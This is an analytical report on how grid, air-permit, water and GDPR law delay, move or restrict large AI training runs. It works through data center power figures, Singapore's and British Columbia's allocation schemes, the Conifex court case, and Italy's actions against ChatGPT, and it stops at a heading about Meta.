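# How Power, Environmental, Water and Privacy Law Constrain Frontier AI Training

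## What a large training run needs and which laws reach it

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It uses one or more very large clusters, which are sets of AI chips wired together to work on one task. A run can need as much electricity as a city, along with permitted buildings and generators, cooling, and vast amounts of text and images, some of it personal data. Laws already govern each of these needs, but legislators wrote most of them for other purposes, such as keeping electricity reliable or limiting air pollution. When a law of this kind limits AI development, the limit is an unplanned constraint.

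Four bodies of law affect large training runs. Power law determines who may connect to the grid, when and at what price. Environmental law limits air pollution and requires some agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. Water law determines who may draw water and how much. Privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the use of data about people. How each can affect a training run depends on how such runs work and when in a project the law applies.

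### Training a model and serving it

During training, a model learns through changes to a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers show the model pieces of data, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a recent frontier model, repeating this over a significant share of all the text on the internet takes about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Ostrovsky's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, which the research organization Epoch AI updated in July 2026. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the company serves the model to users, a stage called inference. One reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, so a training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

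Inference is easy to split up because each user's request is separate, so a company can answer it wherever it has spare chips. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. Each handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and after every step they exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same updated parameters. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. To avoid this, Microsoft designed its Fairwater AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so that a single network can join hundreds of thousands of chips, and chose a two-story building partly to shorten the cables, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025).

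A single current Nvidia Blackwell chip can perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier runs use. At a quarter of that peak, a realistic rate, it would need about 2,500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The chips no longer all have to be in one place, though. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and it has linked its sites through a dedicated fiber network. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts is largely inference, so it is probably easier to spread across distant sites than the rest of the work. If a county refuses a two-gigawatt campus, the company may therefore still be able to train on two one-gigawatt campuses in different states.

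### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI keeps a public inventory of large AI data centers, which it builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 these five led it by IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw before cooling and other overheads:

| Site | IT power | Chip owner | Users | Source of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Gas turbines in nearby Mississippi |
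| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | Grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | On-site gas and grid |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | On-site gas for some buildings, grid for others |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | Grid |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 percent of these estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of adjacent sites in the table could easily be wrong. According to the same page, a whole site is not necessarily devoted to one training run. Fairwater Atlanta probably supplies training capacity to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and three companies share Colossus 2.

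Three of the five rely at least partly on on-site generation, power made at or beside the data center. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, feeds Colossus 2 over medium-voltage lines and that Prometheus has two dedicated gas plants of 200 megawatts each. Builders choose on-site gas largely to avoid the queue for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the seven US sites of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that only 2 gigawatts were operating worldwide but that operators planned about 114 gigawatts more. In Atlanta, Microsoft instead picked a site with very reliable grid power and left out on-site generation for the chips, which saved money and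 time.

The 99 sites in the inventory total 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. On average, the sites draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the inventory covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

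Most data center capacity is not used for frontier training. AI made up about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, and the rest was services such as streaming, shopping and banking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the computing capacity built for AI at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used under half, for research, training and inference combined. Final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures.

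Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate that frontier training runs make up perhaps 3 percent of data center activity, or less. The estimate mixes measures of workloads, chips and spending, assumes the whole industry behaves like three companies, and leaves out the experiments that precede a final run. The leading developers' share has also probably grown since 2025. Still, the true figure would have to be far higher for a rule on data centers in general to be mainly a rule on frontier AI.

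### One gigawatt, converted into training

Companies announce data centers in gigawatts, while researchers measure training in computing operations. The developer of the Abilene data center has disclosed how many chips each building holds, which makes it possible to convert between the two.

That number is about 50,000 Blackwell chips. The computing hardware in one building draws 103 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which makes 2.06 kilowatts per chip once each chip carries its share of the memory, ordinary processors and networking. Cooling, power losses and lighting bring the building to about 147 megawatts, or 2.94 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt of total power therefore supports:

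1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.94 kW per chip ≈ 340,000 chips

Colossus 2 provides a check on the number of chips per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports from a company filing that the data center's first 110,000 chips came with 210 megawatts of server power. Adding Epoch AI's standard overheads (14 percent for other computing equipment, then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other facility needs) gives 330,000 to 380,000 chips per gigawatt of total power. If an announced gigawatt covers only IT power, with cooling on top, it implies about 485,000 chips. Companies are inconsistent about whether they report total power or IT power.

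No cluster reaches its theoretical peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of peak in pre-training, the long first phase, and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Take 25 percent, and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

340,000 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations

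This is about 37 times the 10²⁶ that Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier model. The total would be 2.2 × 10²⁷ at 15 percent utilization and 5.1 × 10²⁷ at 35 percent. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve each of these totals.

Suppose the utility can supply only half the power. The site then holds 170,000 chips and performs 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or the original total in 200. If the site instead gets full power six months late, the run still performs the same 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations on the same chips. But the company loses the roughly 6.7 × 10²⁷ operations the site would have performed during the delay, and it falls behind competitors. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site planned to match the record on opening day would have about 55 percent of the record capacity if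 it opened six months late. Relative to rivals, a six-month delay therefore sets the company back nearly as much as losing half the power, provided the rivals keep to schedule. A rule that delayed every company equally would leave their order unchanged.

By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 100 days needs only about 9,300 of these chips and 27 megawatts, far less than any campus in the table. Developers use many more chips to finish sooner and to train larger models. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year, a trend that would bring it to 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Limits on power therefore mostly constrain runs larger than today's, and would do little to prevent someone from repeating a run that a leading developer has already done.

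### From choosing a site to releasing a model

A company, or a builder working for it, chooses land, secures electricity, obtains permits, builds the data center and installs chips. The company then trains the model and releases it. Staff gather and prepare the data during much of this process. The table shows the steps at which each body of law applies. Besides the report's four areas of law, it includes local land-use law, because county and town boards often use it to act on residents' worries about power and water.

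| Stage | Law | Who decides | What that body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Land use | County board or town council | Refuse, attach terms, or delay through a moratorium (a temporary halt on approvals) |
| Securing electricity | Power | Utility or grid operator; state utility commission | Delay, attach terms; outright refusal is less common |
| Before construction | Environmental | Air-quality agency; any agency with a duty of environmental review | Refuse a permit, delay, attach terms; fine a company that builds without one |
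| Arranging cooling | Water | State water agency; local water supplier | Refuse, cap the volume, attach terms |
| Gathering data and training | Privacy | Data protection authority | Order a halt to the use of personal data, attach terms, fine |
| Operating the site | Power, environmental, water | The same bodies as before | Cut supply when the grid is short, enforce permit limits, fine |
| Releasing the model | Privacy | Data protection authority | Delay or restrict the service in its territory, fine |

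At the start of December 2026, a SpaceX data center proposed for Cochise County, Arizona, was still at the siting stage. SpaceX has asked for up to 6 gigawatts there, several times the power of any site now running, and Elon Musk named the project Colossus 3 on November 27. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general had asked the county to postpone a vote set for December 9, and that the county was drafting its reply. The company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and gas turbines may supply power until the grid can.

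Securing this much electricity requires large-load interconnection, in which the utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the new demand, then prices and approves the connection. Regulators tend to attach terms at this stage. In Indiana, where Amazon's New Carlisle site needs power from the utility Indiana Michigan Power, the state commission approved rules in February 2025 that require new large customers to make long-term financial commitments. According to Sailo (2025), the rules are meant to keep the cost of serving these customers off other customers' bills. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had joined the settlement behind the rules. Terms can also include curtailment, a temporary cut in a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. Training can handle curtailment better than inference because developers can save a run's progress and resume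 it later, and Cleanview notes that training does not need the same guarantees of constant power.

Nearly every site needs an air permit, because even a data center on the grid keeps diesel generators for emergencies. A plant that could emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant needs a major-source air permit under the US Clean Air Act before construction starts. Approval can be quick. Texas cleared a 360-megawatt gas plant for Abilene six days after the builder filed, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Some projects also need an environmental review, a study that an agency must make before it approves them. The federal version, under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), requires the agency to examine a project's effects but not to refuse a harmful project, and its main effect on a builder is delay.

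Water law matters most for sites that cool by evaporation, because they withdraw water and do not return it, which is called consumptive use. Builders increasingly avoid this with closed loops that circulate the same liquid. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use them, and Microsoft compares the one-time fill at Fairwater to the water 20 homes use in a year. However, closed loops use more electricity than evaporative cooling, so a company that avoids a dispute over water has to secure more electricity under power law.

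These approvals come long before any training. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, builders started clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, seven buildings were running by June 2025, and the site passed one gigawatt in October 2026. The air permit application for the next expansion dates from May 2026, and Epoch AI expects those buildings to operate in March 2028. An agency that refused the permit would therefore be acting nearly two years before the chips ran, and could not know which model they would train.

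Privacy law regulates the personal data used in training rather than the data center. Under the GDPR, a company training on personal data needs a legal ground, commonly legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the use passes a set of tests. Whether the GDPR applies depends on where the company is established and whether it serves or monitors people in the EU, so moving a cluster from Ohio to Texas makes no difference. A data protection authority can order the company to stop using the data, and the largest fines reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

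### Stopping, delaying and moving

A law stops a training run if nobody ever carries out that computation anywhere. It delays a run if the developer carries it out later than planned. It moves a run if the developer keeps to the schedule by changing the project's location, power source or legal form. Such changes are called displacement. One decision can have more than one of these effects, as when a company loses a site, spends four months finding another and trains there.

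Unfinished power plants delayed Meta's Prometheus campus, and no regulator appears to have been involved. To build quickly, Meta put up weatherproof tents instead of ordinary buildings. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the northern part of the campus looked complete but had no power because the gas plants meant to supply them were not running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that six came into use at the end of November and that the other six may not be in use until mid-2028. A late permit or grid connection would have had the same result.

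Colossus 2 shows how little a company may need to move to come under different regulators. xAI (now SpaceXAI) kept the chips in Tennessee, but as opposition to more gas turbines rose in Memphis, it bought a former power plant six miles away in Mississippi. Regulators there let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

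It is much harder to establish that a project was stopped, because a company can cancel it at one site and build the capacity elsewhere. OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft then took up a 900-megawatt site next door. Cost partly explains why companies move projects instead of abandoning them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. A company that loses a site before installing this equipment can use it elsewhere, so a refusal by one county or air agency leaves most of the planned investment intact.

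A law meant to stop training runs would need different mechanisms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that would track AI chips from the factory, license their use and build limits on computation into the hardware. It would intervene once a run or cluster crossed a set threshold. They note that regulatory proposals often name 10²⁵ operations as a first ceiling, which the one-gigawatt site in the example above would pass in under seven hours. None of the four bodies of law sets such a threshold. An air permit, for example, limits tons of pollutant per year, whatever the chips are computing.

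## 2018 to 2022: the first pauses on data centers and limits on crypto mining

Planners, utilities and their regulators began limiting data centers and cryptocurrency mining several years before AI training needed power on today's scale. They were concerned about land, carbon emissions and electricity shortages, and they mostly turned away cloud companies and cryptocurrency miners. Several of these rules remain in force in revised form, and enough time has passed to see where some of the investment went instead.

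### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centers. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which runs the policy with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), said that data centers used a lot of land, water and energy and added to the country's carbon footprint. The pause covered only new projects. Companies that already had authorization could still build, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

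Singapore lifted its halt on new data centers in 2022 and replaced it with a competition. IMDA and EDB published the criteria in advance and took applications from July 20 to November 21. Winners had to earn the Platinum level of Green Mark, a national certificate for efficient buildings, and explain how they would run a best-in-class facility, according to IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022). In July 2023, EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot* (2023) announced about 80 megawatts of new capacity for four operators: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese company GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reported more than 20 bids.

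These competitions are now the main way to obtain data center capacity in Singapore. A second one opened on December 1, 2025, offering at least 200 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *EDB and IMDA launch 2nd exercise to expand data-centre capacity* (2025). Applicants had to draw at least half their power from green sources, which could include biomethane and low-carbon ammonia, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. EDB and IMDA have since awarded 200 megawatts to four operators, and Pinsent Masons reports that the agencies cited the winners' contribution to advanced computing for AI among their reasons.

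In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, used land-use law to stop approving new data centers for a year while they wrote a policy for them. Projects that already had permits went ahead. When the pause ended in 2020, Amsterdam confined new data centers to a few designated zones and allowed about 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) of growth until 2030. In February 2022 the national government added a nine-month halt on data centers over 10 hectares and 70 megawatts, but exempted locations in two northern municipalities that already hosted such sites. Meta, whose proposed campus at Zeewolde had provoked much of the opposition, abandoned the project that July.

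In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed the grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in an area short of power, whether it could bring its own generation, and whether it could reduce demand on request. Ireland never declared a moratorium, which the CRU had said would be inappropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* concludes that the criteria were onerous enough to amount to one. The grid operator EirGrid did not expect to connect new data centers around Dublin before 2028.

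The restriction stopped new data centers from joining the grid, but those that already had connection agreements kept growing into the capacity they had contracted. Their share of Irish electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to around 22 percent, and they now account for about half of metered consumption in the Dublin and Meath region, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. Some developers applied to connect to the gas network instead, planning to generate all their own power.

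In Ireland, a new policy replaced the 2021 direction on December 12, 2025. For data centers above 10 MVA, the criteria include new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of annual consumption, and location, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the data centers must also supply power to the wider market. Large data centers in Ireland now need generation on or near the site to connect to the grid, while those in Texas and Ohio can use on-site generation to avoid the grid queue.

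### How much moved to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the usual example of displacement. Market trackers put its data center capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,000 megawatts in 2024, although the 2024 figure includes sites under construction or only committed. GDS and AirTrunk, which both won capacity in Singapore's 2023 awards, also built campuses in Johor.

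The bids in Singapore's first competition roughly show how much demand the government turned away. The four winners received an average of 20 megawatts each. If the other bids were similar in size, the applicants together wanted at least 400 megawatts and Singapore refused at least 320, which is less than a third of Johor's 2024 total. The demand turned away may have been higher, because companies that had already chosen Malaysia had less reason to bid.

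Other causes probably account for most of the rest of Johor's growth. Johor still had almost no capacity two years into the halt. Construction times explain part of that lag, but the fastest growth came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised demand for AI computing worldwide. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor than in Singapore, and Malaysia's national utility began fast-tracking data center connections in 2023. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Singapore had about 1,400 megawatts of data centers in 2024, and the small island would probably have struggled to fit another 1,000 even without a halt. The halt probably pushed the first few hundred megawatts across the strait and made Johor a familiar place to build, with AI demand driving the later growth.

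### Rules for one kind of computing

Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin restricted data centers regardless of what they computed, while New York, Québec and British Columbia singled out cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve mathematical problems to validate transactions and earn new coins. Electricity is a miner's largest running cost, so miners look for regions where it is cheap, such as those with hydroelectric dams or underused power plants.

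In November 2022, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that barred the state's environmental agency for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fueled power plants that supplied crypto miners directly. The law covered only proof-of-work mining, the energy-intensive method that Bitcoin uses. Miners who bought power from the grid were exempt, and an existing plant could renew its permit if it did not increase the electricity it supplied for mining. The law also ordered a study of the industry's environmental effects.

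Under this law, whether a gas plant could get a permit depended on the algorithm its customer ran. The moratorium would not have applied to a company that asked to burn the same gas in the same turbine to train an AI model. It lapsed in November 2024, before the state's 2026 order on data centers.

Québec rationed grid power instead. In 2018, miners rushed to request electricity from Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, and the province's energy regulator suspended the requests while it worked out terms. Under the resulting framework, miners pay higher rates and share a capped supply of electricity, as Justice Riley (2025) describes in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*. The regulator set aside 300 megawatts for new mining projects in 2019, on top of 368 megawatts that Hydro-Québec and municipal utilities had already agreed to supply. Hydro-Québec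 has since proposed a higher rate for data centers too. Those that need more than 5 megawatts would pay about 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double the current rate for large customers, according to the law firm BLG (2026).

British Columbia followed in December 2022, when the provincial cabinet ordered the utilities commission to release BC Hydro for 18 months from its duty to serve new crypto mining projects. BC Hydro is a public utility that supplies about 95 percent of the province's electricity. It had forecast an energy surplus until about 2031, but it made that forecast before the miners arrived. Their pending requests totaled 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes.

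### The Conifex litigation

Conifex, a forestry and power company, had requested 150 megawatts for each of two sites in the province, one at Salmon Valley and one at Ashton Creek. It planned to begin with crypto mining and add AI customers later. The order named both projects, and in January 2023 BC Hydro removed them from its queue for connections. The pause did not apply to a third Conifex site, which would start at 3 megawatts. The company went to court, lost in February 2024 and lost its appeal in March 2025.

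The dispute was over a utility's duty to serve everyone in its area without "undue discrimination," which it accepts in return for the exclusive right to sell power there. Conifex argued that cabinet had cut it off because of what it would do with the electricity, and that the commission had no power to approve such discrimination. Older Canadian cases supported the company. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a city's higher water rates for distilleries, and in 1951 an Ontario court ruled that a town could not shut off water to a rendering plant because the public disliked its emissions.

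BC Hydro answered that none of those cases involved a difference in the cost of serving the customer. The appeal court accepted this distinction. As Riley explains, a utility may not discriminate by a customer's personal characteristics, but it may treat a class of customers differently if their pattern of electricity use affects costs or supply. The commission had applied the same test before, refusing a special rate for low-income households and approving one for ships that plug in at port.

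The court thought miners met the test because they need very large amounts of power and run almost all the time. At 95 percent utilization, Conifex's two sites would have consumed about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, while no existing BC Hydro customer site used more than 1 million.

The court rejected Conifex's argument that its projects would not harm other customers. Conifex relied on BC Hydro's tariff, under which a new industrial customer pays for its own connection and the utility has to serve it only when able to do so. The court found that Conifex had assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. It also found that Conifex had counted the cost of connecting the sites but not the effect of so much extra demand, which could force BC Hydro into unplanned investment and raise rates for everyone.

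The court also held that the order would be valid even if it did discriminate. Cabinet sets energy policy and may direct the commission for reasons the commission could not consider by itself, as long as the order does not contradict the broader aims of the utilities law. Cabinet could also waive the hearing the commission would normally have to hold. Governments in British Columbia use such orders fairly often, sometimes controversially, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary freeze on cryptocurrency interconnections*.

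The judges asked only whether cabinet's reading of its powers was reasonable, an easier test to meet than whether it was correct, so the decision is narrower than it may look. The trial judge had said that a complete moratorium, unlike a pause, would require legislation. The legislature passed that legislation in May 2024, an amendment that lets cabinet regulate electricity service for mining, and cabinet used the new power to extend the pause for another 18 months.

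By then Conifex had told BC Hydro that it would drop mining and serve AI companies instead. It argued that its connection requests were unchanged, so the projects should go ahead. This would have let the company keep its sites and its 300 megawatts while avoiding the restrictions on crypto mining by changing its customers. The appeal court left the question of the connection queue to the utilities commission.

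If Conifex was right that the switch made no electrical difference, the court's first ground would support limits on AI data centers as readily as limits on miners. But it would give a utility no reason to prefer one to the other, still less to distinguish between two AI models training on identical chips. A rule of that kind would need the second ground or a new statute. (US law treats a regulator's hidden or improper purpose under separate doctrines.)

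### British Columbia's allocation for AI

The province chose a new statute, Bill 31 of 2025, which requires AI and data center projects of 10 megawatts or more to compete for power but exempts mining, forestry, manufacturing and liquefied natural gas from the competition. CFJC Today reports that the province has also made its ban on new connections for crypto miners permanent, and that the energy minister, Adrian Dix, justified the competition by pointing to rising electricity rates in parts of the United States.

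BC Hydro (2026) offered 300 megawatts for AI data centers and 100 megawatts for conventional ones in the first round, which covers two years from February 1, 2026. Conifex had requested as much power for its two sites as the whole AI share. Unsuccessful applicants cannot join the connection queue, and they lose their place if they are already in it. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), projects could continue under the old process if they had signed an agreement for the later stage of BC Hydro's engineering studies or paid a design deposit.

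To qualify, an applicant had to accept a price at least 10 percent above the normal tariff and agree to curtailment without compensation. The minimum commitment is a cut of 10 percent of the project's load for 144 hours a year, on 24 hours' notice. That is about 0.16 percent of the electricity a site would use running at full load all year, so it would barely slow a training run. BC Hydro then scored the applications:

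| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro, including revenue and available curtailment | 30% |
| Data sovereignty, including the degree of foreign control | 30% |
| Jobs, training and other economic benefits | 20% |
| Environmental effects, including efficiency in power and water | 10% |
| Benefits to and effects on First Nations | 10% |

None of these criteria concerns the safety of the AI systems that would run there, but the weight given to foreign control puts the large American developers at a disadvantage. The process also covers any change in how an existing facility uses its electricity, so a miner with a working connection cannot switch it to AI without going through it. Conifex tried to make a similar switch with its place in the queue.

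BC Hydro scheduled its decisions for mid-September 2026. It expects the next call in early 2028, according to its *Questions and answers* (2026). For the year from February 2028, the limits fall to 150 megawatts for AI and 50 megawatts for conventional data centers, according to BLG (2026). These limits are half the current ones but cover one year instead of two, so the annual amount stays the same. No single request may exceed 145 megawatts.

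That last limit matters most for frontier training. A 145-megawatt site could hold about 49,000 Blackwell chips, enough to repeat a recent frontier run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. But it would have less than a quarter of the power of Fairwater Atlanta, the smallest of the five leading sites, so a developer that wants a record-size cluster has to build elsewhere.

British Columbia has shown that a government can lawfully divide electricity among kinds of computing, by allotting 300 megawatts to AI and none to new crypto mines. But it cannot stop the developers it rejects from building in another province. Neighboring Alberta is openly courting data centers, as Johor did when Singapore was closed to new ones.

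## 2023 to 2024: privacy regulators interrupt AI training

A company is still subject to privacy regulators if it builds elsewhere, as cloud companies and crypto miners often did. Between March 2023 and August 2024, regulators in Italy, Ireland and Brazil used privacy law against OpenAI, Meta and X. Each company withdrew a service from one country or left some data out of training, and most then resumed on revised terms.

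### How the GDPR applies to training

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about a person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly, even if the information is already public. A scraped web page may contain a doctor's name and office address, a blogger's account of an illness, or a forum post under a nickname that can be traced to its author. Collecting, storing, filtering and training on that page all count as processing personal data, and the developer needs a legal ground for each.

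The GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data: consent, contract, legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interest. Most of them are hard to apply to scraped text. A developer has no contract with the millions of people who appear in the text, and it cannot realistically ask for their consent because it has no contact with them. In practice, developers rely on legitimate interest, which involves three tests.

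The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's national data protection authorities agree on common positions, gives the fullest official account of those tests in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The first test requires an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so developers of language models should seldom fail this test.

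The company must then show that it needs the data. Training on the data has to serve the stated purpose, and there must be no less intrusive method that would work as well. The use fails this test if a model trained without personal data could do the same job. Regulators also consider whether the amount of personal data is proportionate, which is hard for developers to show when they collect as much text as they can.

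The last test weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Regulators consider how sensitive the information is, how many people it concerns, whether they include children, and whether those people could reasonably expect this use. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. Scraping counts against the company because it collects large amounts of data indiscriminately. A company can improve its position with safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB's examples include skipping websites whose operators object to scraping, replacing real names with invented ones, and waiting between collection and training so that people have time to opt out.

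None of these tests has a numerical threshold, so two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same training run. A company cannot know before it trains that it will pass.

Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground may object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the objection. It can comply before training by removing the person's posts from the dataset, but a trained model contains no separate record to remove, because all the data together shaped its parameters. Regulators therefore pressed companies to provide clear notices and simple objection forms before training began.

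A data protection authority can halt a company's use of personal data, restrict it temporarily, or order the company to erase the data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

Which authority may do this depends on whether and where the company is established in the EU. A company established there deals mainly with a lead authority in the country of its main establishment, which consults the other authorities. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Meta, X and, since 2024, OpenAI. Other authorities can still act when a problem affects only their own country or is urgent, but urgent measures last at most three months. A company that serves people in the EU without an establishment there answers to each national authority separately.

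### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no European establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, could act alone. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit all processing of the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.

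The leak prompted the investigation, but the Garante's case was much broader. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal ground for training on it. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13.

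OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. It had no quick way to remove Italians' data from a trained model, and it continued to offer the same model to users in other countries.

On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their chats. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) states that the company could choose consent or legitimate interest instead, and that people who had never used ChatGPT must also be able to object. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, added objection forms and an age check, and restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after blocking it.

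The investigation continued for another year and a half and ended in a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes €9 million to failings over the legal ground, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 to not reporting the leak to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for failing to run a public information campaign on terms agreed with the authority. The fine equalled 1.58 percent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover.

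The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal ground before launching ChatGPT, because the first draft of its legitimate-interest assessment dated from February 2023. It did not decide whether a company may train on scraped personal data, and it left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid choice. It did not order OpenAI to delete the dataset or the model.

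The decision also shows a limit on how early the GDPR can affect a foreign developer. OpenAI told the Garante that it had collected its web data before it offered the service in the EU, and the Garante treated the GDPR as applying from ChatGPT's release. On that reasoning, a developer with no European establishment or customers can complete a training run before the regulation applies to it and before the authority can restrict its service.

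OpenAI appealed, and on March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine and an order to run a new information campaign. The court ruled solely on jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on February 15, 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it remained responsible for violations already complete by the date of recognition, and that only continuing ones passed to the Irish regulator. Relying on 2019 EDPB guidance, the judge held instead that every pending case must go to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide which regulator had jurisdiction over them.

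The law firm ADVANT Nctm (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026) considers the result equivalent in practice to a defeat on the merits. That seems right for the fine, although the judgment leaves Ireland free to examine the same conduct. The ruling also makes it easier for a company under investigation in several countries to move all the cases to one regulator by establishing itself in that regulator's country before the others finish. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the leak and before the Garante's first order (PPC Land, 2026), but the court made no finding about the company's motives.

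By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The temporary order of 2023 achieved more than the fine. Within a month, the order made OpenAI change its notices and give people a way to object, while the fine took 19 months and was later overturned.

### Meta's European posts

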